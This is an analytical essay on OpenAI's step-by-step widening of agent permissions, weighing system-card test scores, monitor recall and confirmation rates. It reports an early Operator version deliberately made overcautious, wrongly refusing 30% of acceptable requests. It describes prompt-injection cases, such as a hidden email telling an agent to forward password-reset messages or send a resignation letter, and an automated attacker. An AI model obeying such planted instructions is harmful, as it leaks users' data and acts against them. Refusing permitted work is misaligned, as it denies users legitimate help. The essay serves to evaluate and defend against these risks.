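# Absence of observed harm as a reason to widen the permissions of OpenAI's agents

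## What were OpenAI's agents allowed to do, and what is the argument for widening access in steps?

In January 2025 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, released Operator. Operator was an agent, an AI system that takes actions on a user's behalf, such as clicking, buying, sending messages or running code. It worked in a remote browser, separate from the user's machine. By July 2026 OpenAI was offering an agent that could open files on a customer's laptop, work across their email and calendar, and keep going for hours while the customer did something else. Most releases in between added permissions, which are the things an agent is technically allowed to do or reach, such as logged-in sites, files, payments and the network.

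OpenAI defends this gradual widening with a policy it calls iterative deployment, in which it releases systems in stages and uses what it learns from each stage to decide on the next. OpenAI has not formally argued that agents can have more access because nothing terrible has happened so far, though the policy is easy to read that way. After a year of use, the absence of serious harm is a large part of the evidence any company has, so it matters how much the policy depends on it.

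### An inbox with one bad email

Suppose someone asks an agent to tidy their inbox by archiving newsletters, answering easy messages and flagging bills. The agent needs permission to read the mailbox, move messages and send replies. One of the emails it opens looks like a delivery notice but contains instructions, in white text on a white background, for any AI assistant to forward the latest password-reset message to an outside address.

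This is a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in content the agent reads to make it serve the attacker instead of the user. It can work because a language model receives both the user's request and the email as text, and has no fully reliable way to tell which instructions it should follow. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the report on risks and tests published with the product, describes the problem. An agent can also mishandle an inbox without an attacker. When OpenAI tested a version of Operator without safeguards, its mistakes included sending an email to the wrong recipient and removing labels from messages in bulk.

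Two safeguards rely on the user to stop harmful actions. The first is confirmation, in which the agent asks the user to approve an action before taking it. In one of OpenAI's sample exchanges, Operator has selected every message under a Gmail label and asks whether it should delete them. The second is watch mode, which halts the agent on sensitive sites, including email, if the user goes idle or leaves the page. In the tidy-inbox case, the user would see a draft forwarding a password-reset message to a stranger and could then refuse to send it. That would be a near miss, a failure that could have caused harm but was stopped or happened not to. If the user clicks "yes" without reading, or the agent never asks, the harm occurs, and the only trace may be an extra line in the sent folder.

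The harm the delivery notice can do depends on the agent's permissions. An agent that can only read and summarise might produce a false summary, while one that can also send messages can leak information. Operator opened the mailbox in a remote browser, and the user had to stay at the screen. ChatGPT agent, released six months later, could also read outside accounts through links that OpenAI calls connectors, and it could run code in a terminal. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that injections might do more damage than in earlier launches because the agent had more tools available at the same time.

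OpenAI then released Atlas, a browser with ChatGPT built in, where the agent worked among the sites the user was already logged in to. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) warned customers about instructions hidden in webpages and emails. The latest change, described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026), lets a task start whenever a new Gmail message arrives. It has been available since 25 August 2026 to organisations whose administrators switch it on. Under a task like that, the arrival of the delivery notice could start the agent without anyone asking for a tidy inbox.

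### What each release added

Most of what follows comes from OpenAI's own documents. Besides those already named, they are *ChatGPT Atlas* (2026), the browser's release notes; *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), the launch post for ChatGPT Work; and *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, a help page on the move away from Atlas.

| Date | Release | Newly allowed | Still off limits, or held back |
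|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Operator | Clicking and typing in a remote browser, for instance to order groceries or book a table | OpenAI barred stock trades, banking transactions and high-stakes decisions. Confirmations before purchases and emails; watch mode on email sites; a limited group of users |
| May 2025 | Operator on the o3 model | No new permission: a newer model replaced GPT-4o in the same remote browser | No terminal |
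| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | A terminal, and connectors to accounts such as Google Drive, alongside the remote browser | OpenAI barred account transfers, gambling and purchases of regulated goods, turned memory off and kept the terminal's network access narrow. Watch mode stayed |
| September 2025 | Instant Checkout (since withdrawn) | Buying a product inside a chat, at first from Etsy sellers in the United States | One item per order, and the user had to confirm it |
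| October 2025 | Agent mode in Atlas (since withdrawn) | Acting in the user's own browser, on sites where the user is logged in | OpenAI ruled out running code in the browser, downloading files, installing extensions and reaching other apps or files. OpenAI also excluded saved passwords, autofill data and ChatGPT's memories |
| July 2026 | ChatGPT Work and the new desktop browser | Tasks lasting hours across connected apps; local files; clicking and typing in desktop programs; scheduled tasks. For the browser, OpenAI listed downloads, multiple tabs and account login | OpenAI described approvals for important actions, an automatic review of some actions, and limits that administrators can set |

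The kind of limit changes down the last column. Operator and Atlas came with flat prohibitions, whereas in the launch post for Work, OpenAI mostly described settings. The user decides what the agent can reach and when it must ask, and administrators can restrict its tools and network access. There is also auto-review, in which one of OpenAI's models checks important actions in connected tools before they happen. The model may well still be trained to follow individual prohibitions, but the post doesn't list them as OpenAI did for the Atlas agent.

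Some of the earlier limits were provisional from the start. In July 2025, OpenAI wrote "We may revisit this in the future" about watch mode, the terminal restrictions and the disabling of memory. It gave grounds for revisiting a limit only in the case of watch mode, citing progress on other safeguards and what it learned from deployment. OpenAI therefore tied the loosening of watch mode to experience in use, but did not specify what experience would be enough.

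OpenAI has since loosened the terminal limit, at least in the successor product, Work. In 2025 the terminal could send only GET requests, which fetch data from a server, and only for images and certain datasets. The developer Willison (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Work*, tried the cloud version of Work in August 2026 and found an environment for running code with internet access, a full Chrome browser, and files that persist between sessions. Watch mode is a poor fit for a product that people buy to work while they are away. OpenAI's launch post for Work mentions neither watch mode nor the memory restriction.

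OpenAI's clearest reversal was on downloads. In October 2025 it listed downloading files among the things the Atlas agent could not do. In July 2026 it announced that the browser in the desktop app would support downloads, where available, and presented this as building on what it had learned from Atlas. It gave no safety reason for the change. A downloaded file can carry malicious code or further hidden instructions, so the change expands what an attacker might try.

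Much of the widening happened between the major launches. In March 2026, according to OpenAI's notes for business and education customers, ChatGPT gained "write actions" in Google and Microsoft apps, such as drafting emails and setting up meetings. In April it could send mail from a shared Outlook mailbox. Administrators had to enable the write actions first. OpenAI also introduced shared agents for teams that month. *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes them as able to handle long-running workflows. On 8 June a new default for connected apps let ChatGPT read from them automatically and ask only before "important actions", roughly those that have an effect outside ChatGPT, expose sensitive information or are hard to undo.

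In August OpenAI let the desktop app on recent Macs read a user's text messages and send new ones. By default, the user had to approve the text and recipients before the app sent a message. In September OpenAI gave administrators finer control over browsers, including uploads, downloads and how long an approval for a site lasts. On 15 October it announced that Work could control tabs in Google's Chrome browser to send messages, fill in forms and download files, according to NDTV Profit's *ChatGPT Can Now Fill Out Forms And Send Messages In Chrome* (2026). International Business Times' *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs* adds that, with the right permissions, Work can do this on sites where the user is already signed in, such as Gmail or Salesforce. By November OpenAI had retired ChatGPT agent and was sending its users to Work, according to Quick Online Tips' *How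 to Use ChatGPT Agent in 2026* (2026).

### What OpenAI means by iterative deployment

OpenAI was widening access in steps before it had agents. In 2020 it began letting outside developers build on GPT-3, an early language model. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) described the method as starting with a small user base, learning about safety at that scale, and building the lessons in before any larger launch. OpenAI had also just dropped its waiting list for developers, citing greater confidence in its ability to detect and respond to misuse. A claim about detection is a better reason to widen access than an absence of complaints.

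By March 2025, OpenAI had made a more theoretical case for this idea in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company used to picture artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a sudden jump from toy systems to world-changing ones. On that view, it made sense to practice by treating current systems with outsized caution, as OpenAI did when it at first declined to release GPT-2. OpenAI now expects a continuous series of increasingly useful systems, where the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one, so it concluded that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It also said that some future models might be too risky for general release, and that it might then limit them to trusted users or controlled settings.

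The most recent full statement of this argument is OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, dated 20 July 2026, eleven days after the launch of Work. OpenAI argued that test conditions will never perfectly match actual use, so developers should pair testing with limited, monitored deployment that they can pause or roll back. They can then use what they learn to improve safeguards "before access expands".

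OpenAI doesn't infer in any of these statements that agents can be given more access because no harm has been seen. It describes finding problems and fixing them, which is nearly the opposite of being reassured by seeing no harm. The launch post for Work is more loosely worded. In it, OpenAI credited Atlas and its users with teaching it how agents can make work in a browser more useful, but it didn't present that lesson as a finding about safety.

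### Why anyone would release an agent in order to learn about it

The case for widening access in steps is good, partly because testers cannot safely try everything before launch. Before launching Operator, OpenAI had people in twenty countries red-team it, that is, try to make it fail before real attackers did. Because Operator acted on the live internet, OpenAI advised the testers to avoid tasks that could do real harm, and they sometimes built mock websites, databases and emails to attack instead. OpenAI concluded that the findings might not capture the worst real-world risks, so it would begin with a limited group of users whom it could monitor closely.

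More testers would not remove the difficulty. Such a test usually measures an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that make the agent do what the attacker wants, and it includes only attacks the testers thought of. A criminal with money at stake is more likely to be an adaptive attacker, who studies the defence and changes the attack until it works. The open web also contains many oddities that nobody designed as attacks, such as broken forms or pages written as commands to the reader. A laboratory can copy some of these once someone has seen them, but it is much worse at predicting them.

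OpenAI's early experience supports this. Before releasing GPT-3, OpenAI worried most about propaganda campaigns, and it capped the length of the model's outputs because earlier campaigns had used long misleading articles. The misuse it found after release included spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. A pilot study then showed that the length caps had little effect on violations of OpenAI's rules. The company had focused on the wrong risk, and it could hardly have learned this without releasing the model.

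Supporters of widening access in steps can also argue, more forcefully than OpenAI does, that holding an agent back carries its own risk. Models improve whether or not anybody releases an agent. A company that waited two more years before giving an agent access to email would run its first trial with a more powerful system, on users who hadn't learned to be wary, and with defences that no criminal had tested. The mistakes would still happen, but all at once and with more at stake. OpenAI makes the milder argument that gradual release gives society time to adapt.

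I would not, on this argument alone, conclude that the release has to be public.

A company can learn a good deal from a product it has not released. OpenAI's best recent example involves a model built for very long tasks, which it gave to a few of its own staff but not to the public. OpenAI saw failures that its tests had missed, paused access, and restored it after adding safeguards. But staff use does not expose the agent to outsiders who profit from fooling it, and those are the people who matter for prompt injection.

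### Five premises

Taken as a reason to grant agents further permissions, iterative deployment depends on five claims:

1. The stakes are low at the early stages.
2. Use reveals the risks that matter.
3. Someone notices the problems when they occur.
4. Fixes arrive before access widens.
5. What OpenAI learns from one permission carries over to the next.

OpenAI makes only part of the claim about low stakes. It wrote of learning at small scale, and it had Operator refuse certain high-risk tasks "in this early stage". A small release limits the number of victims but doesn't protect a user whose password-reset email goes to a stranger. Not every first release has been small, either. OpenAI launched Atlas worldwide on Mac computers on its first day, with agent mode in preview for Plus, Pro and Business customers.

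The claim OpenAI makes most openly is that use reveals risks, and the history of GPT-3 supports it. The argument also assumes, without saying so, that use reveals the risks that matter, including rare ones and ones that attackers have not yet tried to exploit. Whether it does depends on exposure, the number of occasions on which a given harm could have happened. If an agent tidies a million inboxes and none of them contains a hostile email, it has had no exposure to prompt injection.

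OpenAI has promised to monitor for problems, and in 2022, to its credit, it also asked what kinds of incidents it might still be failing to detect. A record without observed harm supports wider access only if the detection probability, the chance that a harm is noticed and traced to the agent once it has happened, is reasonably high. OpenAI could follow its own staff's sessions closely, but it is unclear whether anyone would trace a leaked email back to a customer's agent. Without knowing that, a year with no reported harm could mean either that the agents were safe or that harms went undetected.

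Both the Operator card and the statement of July 2026 explicitly put repair before wider access. Neither passage specifies how much proof of repair is enough. Other safety-critical industries use a safety case for this, which is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

OpenAI itself hedges the claim that lessons carry over, writing that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for future systems. That hedge is about new models and training methods. Widening permissions requires lessons to carry over from one kind of access to another, such as from reading to sending or from a browser to a whole computer, and OpenAI doesn't argue that they do in its general statements of the policy. If a year of Operator had shown that users reliably catch bad emails at the confirmation step, OpenAI would have learned something useful about agents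 with someone at the screen, but rather little about an agent that starts running at three in the morning because a message has arrived.

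## What did OpenAI's tests show before Operator and ChatGPT agent were released?

Before launching Operator and ChatGPT agent, OpenAI tested them mostly on failures it already knew about, often with few examples. The results are decent evidence that its safeguards worked on those failures, but much weaker evidence of how the agents would handle attacks nobody at OpenAI had seen. Scores on two of the more worrying tests fell between the second version of Operator and ChatGPT agent, which could do considerably more.

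OpenAI considered risks that could come from a hostile website, a mistake by the model, or a user asking Operator for something harmful. OpenAI tested each kind of risk separately, and the tests for hostile websites need the most care to interpret.

### Thirty-one attacks that had worked before

OpenAI tested Operator against prompt injections in 31 scenarios, each of which some older version of the model had been vulnerable to. A program could check whether each attack had succeeded. The attacks succeeded in 62% of scenarios with no safeguards, 47% when OpenAI only added warnings to the model's prompt, and 23% with the final model.

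OpenAI then reviewed the examples by hand and judged that only one truly concerning case remained. A separate monitoring system caught it, and watch mode covered it too. So 23% probably overstates the danger in one respect, since some of these "successes" would have done little damage. OpenAI didn't describe the other cases or explain what made a case concerning, so outsiders can't check its judgment.

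OpenAI's launch post, *Computer using agent*, gave a more favourable picture than the system card. It reported that the model recognised "all but one case" from an early internal red-teaming session. That may be the same result after the manual review, or it may come from a different set of attacks. Either way, someone who read only the post would not have known that the model was still susceptible to the attack in nearly a quarter of the card's scenarios.

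A 23% failure rate on 31 scenarios is about 7 failures, so we can estimate its precision by calculating a 95% confidence interval for 7 failures in 31 trials. Such an interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. The textbook method, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly for small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) checked it on simulated data where the true rate was known. Even with 100 questions, the method's "95%" intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. If a model passes every question, the interval has zero width, which would mean the test had shown that the model never fails.

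Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also settles on Wilson for pass/fail tests. If *n* is the number of trials, *p* the observed share of failures and *z* = 1.96, the Wilson interval is:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With 7 failures in 31, the interval for the model's failure rate runs from about 11% to 40%. For the model without safeguards, it runs from about 44% to 76%, taking its 62% failure rate as 19 in 31. The intervals don't overlap, so OpenAI's training very likely made the model more resistant to this kind of scenario.

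No whole number of failures out of 31 scenarios gives 62% or 47%. Nineteen failures, for example, would be 61%, and twenty would be 65%. OpenAI may have run each scenario several times and averaged the results, but it doesn't explain this in the card. Repeated runs would measure the model's behaviour on those 31 scenarios more precisely, but would add no information about its behaviour in other scenarios.

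The bigger problem is that the interval assumes OpenAI drew the scenarios at random from the attacks Operator would meet in use. OpenAI actually picked them because they had worked before, which probably makes them harder to defend against than the average hostile page. But OpenAI knew these weaknesses while it was building the defences, which makes them easier to defend against than a new attack. The card doesn't specify whether OpenAI kept the scenarios out of training. It's hard to tell from outside which bias is larger. The range of 11% to 40% covers only the uncertainty from having few scenarios, so the rate against real attackers could lie outside it.

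OpenAI repeated the injection test in May 2025, when it moved Operator to o3, a newer reasoning model. In an addendum to the o3 system card, OpenAI (2025) reported "a reduced base level of susceptibility", 20% compared with 23% for the previous model. The test had 31 scenarios, so the improvement is smaller than one scenario (3.2 points). The result is some evidence that the new model was no worse, which was roughly what OpenAI needed to know because Operator gained no new permissions with the change.

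Operator scored better in an outside test. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) used a mock environment that joined websites to a desktop computer, with instructions hidden in places where a stranger could really write, such as forum comments, chat messages and shared files. Each agent started directly at the injected text, so it couldn't pass by failing to reach it. Operator carried out the attacker's goal in 7.6% of cases, the lowest rate of any agent in this part of the study. An agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 42.9%.

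The benchmark's 864 examples combine 9 user tasks, 24 attacker goals and 4 wordings, so it contains far fewer than 864 independent attacks. Liao and colleagues also found that agents tried to carry out the attacker's goal more often than they succeeded, and attributed many of the failures to lack of skill. This could also apply to Operator. In OpenAI's own tests, Operator garbled long strings such as API keys, the passwords that programs use, because it copied them from the screen by sight. An agent that misreads a key will leak an incorrect one. If some of Operator's safety came from such errors, a later agent with a terminal would lose that protection, because a terminal can copy text exactly.

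### The monitor

OpenAI also ran a second model that watched Operator's screen and paused the task if it suspected an injection. In OpenAI's test on 77 injection attempts from red-teaming sessions, this monitor caught all but one (99% recall). OpenAI called the missed example borderline and noted that it hadn't worked on Operator. The 95% interval for the miss rate is about 0.2% to 7%, so this estimate is much more precise than the one from 31 scenarios.

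After one red-teaming session turned up new attacks, OpenAI raised the monitor's recall from 79% to 99% in one day. This is the best evidence in the system card for iterative deployment. Training a new model takes months, but if OpenAI can fix a monitor in a day, seeing an attack early is very useful.

Before the fix, the monitor was missing about one attack in five, which OpenAI learned because a tester thought of a new attack. If the 79% and 99% figures come from the same 77 attempts, the monitor had missed 16 of them, and the 99% measures how well it caught attacks that OpenAI had just patched. Its catch rate against new attacks is probably closer to 79%, and perhaps lower, since some of the 77 attacks must have been familiar already.

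The monitor also raised false alarms, flagging 46 of 13,704 harmless screens from normal use, or about one in 300. If the flags fell at random, a task that took 100 screens would have more than a one-in-four chance of a needless interruption. OpenAI reported a precision of 90%, meaning that nine in ten alarms in the test were genuine, but attacks were far more common in the test than they are in ordinary browsing. If one screen in 10,000 carried an attack, the monitor would raise about 34 false alarms for each real one, and users might reasonably get into the habit of clicking "continue".

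### Mistakes without an attacker

OpenAI's test for the model's own errors came closest to sampling ordinary use. OpenAI ran Operator without safeguards on 100 prompts resembling the tasks it expected from users, such as making purchases and managing email. Operator made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed 8 within a few minutes, but the other 5 were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe. Besides the misdirected email and the lost labels, Operator set a medication reminder for the wrong date and ordered the wrong item from a food delivery service. The 95% interval is about 8% to 21% for the overall error rate and about 2% to 11% for the rate of serious errors.

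OpenAI wrote that confirmations reduced this risk by approximately 90%, but did not explain how it arrived at the figure. In a separate test that OpenAI published, covering 607 tasks and 20 kinds of risky action, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have. A test of that size gives a 95% confidence interval of about 90% to 94%. If the agent asks 92% of the time and the risk falls by 90%, users must be catching nearly every mistake the agent shows them, and OpenAI published no test of whether they do.

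Even if the 90% reduction holds for the 5 serious errors, about one task in 200 would still go wrong in a way that is hard to undo. That was tolerable for a small preview whose users had to watch the screen, but over a million tasks it would mean 5,000 serious errors. The estimate is crude, and later models may be far more careful. Still, it suggests that if nobody reports harm from a widely used agent with this error rate, the most likely explanation is that harm is happening but people aren't reporting it.

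OpenAI reran the confirmation test on the o3 Operator, which scored 94% against 92% for its predecessor and asked before every financial transaction in the set. For leaks of private data, OpenAI reviewed 9 scenarios by hand and concluded that there was "a low level of residual risk", but didn't report how many the model passed. The system card for ChatGPT agent, published two months later, lists confirmation scores of 92.1% and 90.8% for the same two Operators. OpenAI may have changed the test or just run it again, and it doesn't say which. The scores moved by one or two points while the models stayed the same, so a difference of that size between two models is weak evidence that one asks for confirmation more reliably.

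Comparing the cards is even shakier on StrongREJECT, an academic test of whether users can trick a model into breaking its rules. The original Operator card lists 0.66 for Operator and 0.37 for plain GPT-4o, while the o3 addendum lists 0.97 for the new Operator and 0.37 for the old one. The cards name different scoring methods, so the repeated 0.37 could be a coincidence, but it looks as if OpenAI copied GPT-4o's score by mistake. The apparent rise from 0.37 to 0.97 is therefore best ignored.

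The o3 version of Operator did clearly better than the first version in the tests for harmful requests. The first version refused 97% of requests for illicit activities, but it also turned down 30% of the requests it should have accepted. The o3 version refused all the illicit requests and wrongly turned down only 13% of the acceptable ones. OpenAI had deliberately made Operator overcautious at launch, and it relaxed that caution with no measured loss of safety in these tests.

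### Out of the browser, with no new scores

One early expansion of access came in March 2025, between the two versions of Operator. OpenAI let selected developers build on Operator's underlying model through its API, which other companies' programs use to access OpenAI's models. These developers could now have the model operate a whole computer.

In a note added to the Operator card, OpenAI warned that developers could change the model's basic instructions, which made its rules easier to get around. It also warned that the agent would encounter more prompt injections, and that a successful one could do more damage on a local machine than in a remote browser. The model completed only 38.1% of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer use. OpenAI recommended human oversight and offered developers a ready-made isolated environment to run the agent in.

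The note gives no new safety scores. OpenAI had developers test for broken refusals, harmful mistakes outside the browser and missing confirmations. It reported that existing safeguards "help to mitigate risk" but that mistakes and misuse remained possible. OpenAI may have been right that a restricted preview was an acceptable next step, but it published no figure showing whether the browser results still held on a whole computer.

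### ChatGPT agent's scores against Operator's

For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI published a direct comparison with both versions of Operator. In every row below, a higher score is better.

| Test | Original Operator | o3 Operator | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring irrelevant instructions on a page (visual browser) | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Not leaking data already in the conversation (visual browser) | 75% | 80% | 78% |
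| Not fetching sensitive data and then leaking it (visual browser) | 58% | 75% | 67% |
| Asking for confirmation when it should | 90.8% | 92.1% | 91.0% |
| Refusing high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers | 92% | 98% | 89% |

ChatGPT agent scored higher than the o3 Operator on one of five tests and lower on the other four. Two of the four gaps are a couple of points or less and probably mean nothing. The other two are larger. Attacks that required the agent to fetch private data succeeded 33% of the time against ChatGPT agent, compared with 25% against the o3 Operator. ChatGPT agent also wrongly accepted 11% of high-stakes financial tasks, compared with 2% for the o3 Operator.

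OpenAI did not report how many examples it used for any row, so outsiders cannot calculate confidence intervals for these changes. If it tested each model on a separate sample, it would have needed roughly 250 examples per model to show that the data theft drop, from 75% to 67%, was unlikely to be chance. The financial drop, from 98% to 89%, would need only about 60 per model, and the rise from 89% to 95% would need more than 150. Smaller sets might be enough if both models faced the same examples, as seems likely. The financial drop is therefore probably real, but the data theft drop and the rise could be due to chance.

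ChatGPT agent, released in July, improved on the original Operator in four of the five rows. But it replaced the o3 Operator, which OpenAI had tested in May, and it was somewhat worse than that model at resisting attacks and refusing risky tasks. It also had a terminal and connectors.

The table also lacks injection tests of the new permissions. Its three injection rows all test the visual browser, which Operator already had. OpenAI published one more injection score, 99.5% for a new text-based browser, measured on its own synthetic examples. It published none for instructions hidden in a connected Google Drive or for attacks that use the terminal. The 67% score against theft through the browser is weak evidence about theft through a connector, where the agent can already reach the data. The failure rate does seem to depend on how an attack reaches the agent. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 a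 year later, it found low failure rates for injections typed directly into the chat and higher ones for attacks arriving through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

### OpenAI's answers to the low scores

OpenAI noted beside the prompt-injection scores that they "test only the model's behavior" and leave out the other defences. In the finished product, an attack that worked on the model would still have to get past the monitors and filters, the confirmations, watch mode and the limits on the terminal's network access.

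A monitor can make a large difference. If an attack fools the model one time in three, and a monitor independently catches 99% of attacks, only about one attack in 300 gets through. But this calculation depends heavily on the model and the monitor failing independently. An instruction disguised as a routine step in the user's task might get past both for the same reason, and an attacker who keeps trying will look for instructions like that.

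OpenAI could have answered the question by testing the whole system and publishing the result. For Operator, it had at least published the monitor's recall. For ChatGPT agent, it said it had built multiple monitors and filters against prompt injection and could update them rapidly, but it published no score for them. Outsiders therefore learned less about the defences of the more powerful agent, when OpenAI was asking them to rely more on those defences.

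OpenAI also wrote that the overall confirmation rate of 91% was an underestimate caused by limitations of the test. The rate was higher for critical actions. The agent asked for confirmation 100% of the time before financial transactions and before changing who could access a document, and 99.9% of the time before sending high-stakes messages. If these rates hold up in use, the 89% score on financial refusals matters much less, because an agent that wrongly agrees to transfer money would still stop and ask first.

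Confirmations help less with data theft. OpenAI's list of risks includes the agent typing private details into an online form, and a form can look too ordinary to trigger a critical confirmation. The card also doesn't describe testing confirmations with a hostile page. An agent that reliably asks for confirmation in normal use may do so less reliably after an attacker has persuaded it that the user already agreed.

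OpenAI tested for accidental leaks with 8 tasks that carried a high risk of mistakenly sharing sensitive data. Its staff ran them by hand, and the agent passed all 8. The agent also passed all 10 manual tests of refusing to make high-stakes decisions, such as those about housing or credit, on the basis of sensitive personal data. Perfect scores on so few tests rule out only high failure rates. An agent that leaked data in 31% of such tasks would still pass 8 in a row about 5% of the time (0.69^8 ≈ 0.05). By the same standard, passing 10 out of 10 is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26%. The results don't show that the agent failed anywhere near that often, and OpenAI can fairly claim to have ruled out a leak rate of 50% on such tasks.

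OpenAI acknowledges this problem in the same card's section on dangerous capabilities, where it warns that its intervals can be too narrow for very small datasets, especially when scores are near 0% or 100%. The tables on injections and mistakes have no intervals.

### What the red-teamers did

Many of these tests involved people trying to break the agents. OpenAI's staff attacked Operator first, when it had no safeguards, and were told to step in before it did any real harm. OpenAI then added some protections and invited outsiders to get around them, including by prompt injection. The card names the outside testers and two companies, Scale AI and Lysios. It doesn't give the hours they spent, the number of attacks they tried or how many worked, apart from the 77 attempts that went into the monitor's test set.

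OpenAI disclosed even less about injection attacks on ChatGPT agent. It wrote that "several organizations focused on cybersecurity testing" carried them out, while an internal team concentrated on ways to steal data. It withheld the details of attacks and fixes to avoid helping future attackers. That's a fair reason to withhold a working attack, but a poor one to withhold how many attacks the testers tried and how many succeeded. OpenAI published similar numbers for another danger in the same document.

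That danger was biological weapons, and the numbers have since caused some confusion. The day after the launch, the technology news site VentureBeat reported that red-teamers had submitted 110 attacks, "from prompt injections to biological information extraction attempts", and that 16 exceeded OpenAI's risk thresholds. It presented the results as lessons about the security of agents that can read a company's files.

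In the card, all of those figures are about biology. OpenAI recruited 16 people with PhDs relevant to biosafety and asked them to extract information useful for making a biological weapon. They made 110 submissions that they considered unsafe and flagged 69 others for review. Sixteen of these 179 submissions exceeded OpenAI's thresholds for biological risk. OpenAI either fixed each problem before launch or decided on inspection that the content was allowed. The seven "universal exploits" in VentureBeat's article, which the UK AI Security Institute found, also came from tests on biological questions, so none of these numbers is evidence that an agent can safely read email.

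VentureBeat also presented the injection scores as improvements that resulted from the red-teaming, with the score for data theft through the browser rising from 58% to 67%. Its table compared ChatGPT agent only with the original Operator and omitted the o3 Operator, which had scored 75%, so it didn't show that the score had since declined.

*ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in the independent AI Agent Index, records that the injection tests used OpenAI's internal datasets and lists outside testing only for biology. This slightly understates the outside testing, because security firms also attacked the agent. But OpenAI published neither their names nor their results, so the index had little to record.

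### No passing mark

OpenAI had a rule for which risk ratings would block Operator's release. On the card's web page, OpenAI stated that it could deploy only models rated "medium" or below, after safeguards, under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses for the most severe risks. The framework then covered four areas: persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Operator was rated medium for persuasion and low for the rest. Prompt injection wasn't one of the areas, so in principle Operator could have followed every hidden instruction in a user's inbox and still qualified for release under this rule.

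For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI set more exact standards, again for biology. It required its biology filter to catch at least 95% of biological content. It also stated the group sizes and the smallest effect it could detect in a study of whether the agent helped novices answer questions about making anthrax or abrin, a plant poison.

OpenAI published no equivalent for prompt injections, mistakes or confirmations. It may have had internal targets, and a committee can sensibly weigh mixed scores without a fixed threshold. But OpenAI never publicly committed to a minimum score for resisting data theft, whether the agent had only a browser or could also open the user's connected accounts. When the agent's measured score fell from 75% to 67%, OpenAI still released it with the terminal and connectors, and did not explain in the card why the lower score was good enough.

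## What evidence came with Atlas, Instant Checkout and ChatGPT Work?

OpenAI published a table of test scores for ChatGPT agent. Three months later it launched Atlas, which put an agent in the user's own browser, but the launch post included no test scores. By the time of ChatGPT Work, in July 2026, OpenAI had very good prompt-injection scores for connected apps. It also had evidence of agents taking actions nobody had requested.

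### Atlas and the thousands of hours

In October 2025, OpenAI told customers that an agent with access to logged-in sites and browsing history brought new risks, and it listed the safeguards it had added. The agent couldn't run code or download files, and it would pause on certain sensitive sites, such as those of financial institutions, to make sure the user was watching. OpenAI didn't say whether the pause still covered email, as watch mode had for Operator. Users could also run the agent in a logged-out mode, which limited its ability to act as them on websites.

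On testing, OpenAI wrote that it had run "thousands of hours of focused red-teaming" and referred readers to the ChatGPT agent system card from July. The card does not include that figure. It gives no hours for prompt injection, only for work on biological risk: 40 by the research group FAR.AI, about 10 by two virologists, and 3 to 5 each by seven other experts. That makes 71 to 85 hours, plus some one-hour quizzes for novices.

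Even so, the claim could easily be true. Several security firms and an internal team worked on prompt injections, and ten people working full time for three months would put in about 5,000 hours. But hours measure only effort, and someone deciding whether to give an agent access to their email would want to know how often the attacks still worked afterward.

A bigger problem is that the card's browser tests used a remote browser, while the Atlas agent worked in the user's own browser, with whatever accounts were already logged in. The card, the launch post and OpenAI's December security post all lack scores for an agent working in that setting.

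Outsiders can still learn something about Atlas from the older scores. OpenAI described the new agent as a faster ChatGPT agent built into the browser, so hidden instructions would quite possibly have fooled both about equally often. The scores are a weaker guide to the damage that would follow. ChatGPT agent failed against a third of the attacks that tried to make it fetch and leak private data, and the same failure rate in Atlas would have put a good deal more private data within attackers' reach.

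OpenAI warned users that its safeguards would not stop every attack and asked them to weigh the tradeoffs before giving the agent information. The warning was honest, but users had no scores to help them weigh those tradeoffs.

### The automated attacker

Two months after the launch, OpenAI announced that it had found a new class of prompt injections that worked on the Atlas agent, and that it had already shipped a fix to every user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains the method.

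A language model had found these attacks. OpenAI had trained it by reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error in which a model gets a reward when it succeeds and gradually does more of whatever earned the reward. The process runs roughly as follows:

1. The attacking model writes a candidate injection, such as an email for the user's inbox.
2. It sends the candidate to a simulator, which works out what the browser agent would do on meeting that email.
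3. The simulator returns a full record of the agent's actions and its reasoning.
4. The attacker revises the injection in light of that record and tries again, several times over, before committing to a final version.
5. The final attack works or fails, and the attacker learns from the result.
6. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent against the strongest attacks, concentrating on the ones that currently get through, so that the agent learns to ignore them and stick to the user's request.

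OpenAI also uses the records to improve its monitors and the safety instructions it gives the agent. The attacker can read the agent's full reasoning, which a criminal can't. OpenAI hopes that this access and its computing power will let it find weaknesses before outsiders do.

In OpenAI's example, an attacker planted a malicious email in a user's inbox, telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, it opened the email, mistook the instructions for genuine ones and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI doesn't say whether the agent asked for confirmation first. An attentive user could have refused if it did, but if it didn't, the attack got past two safeguards.

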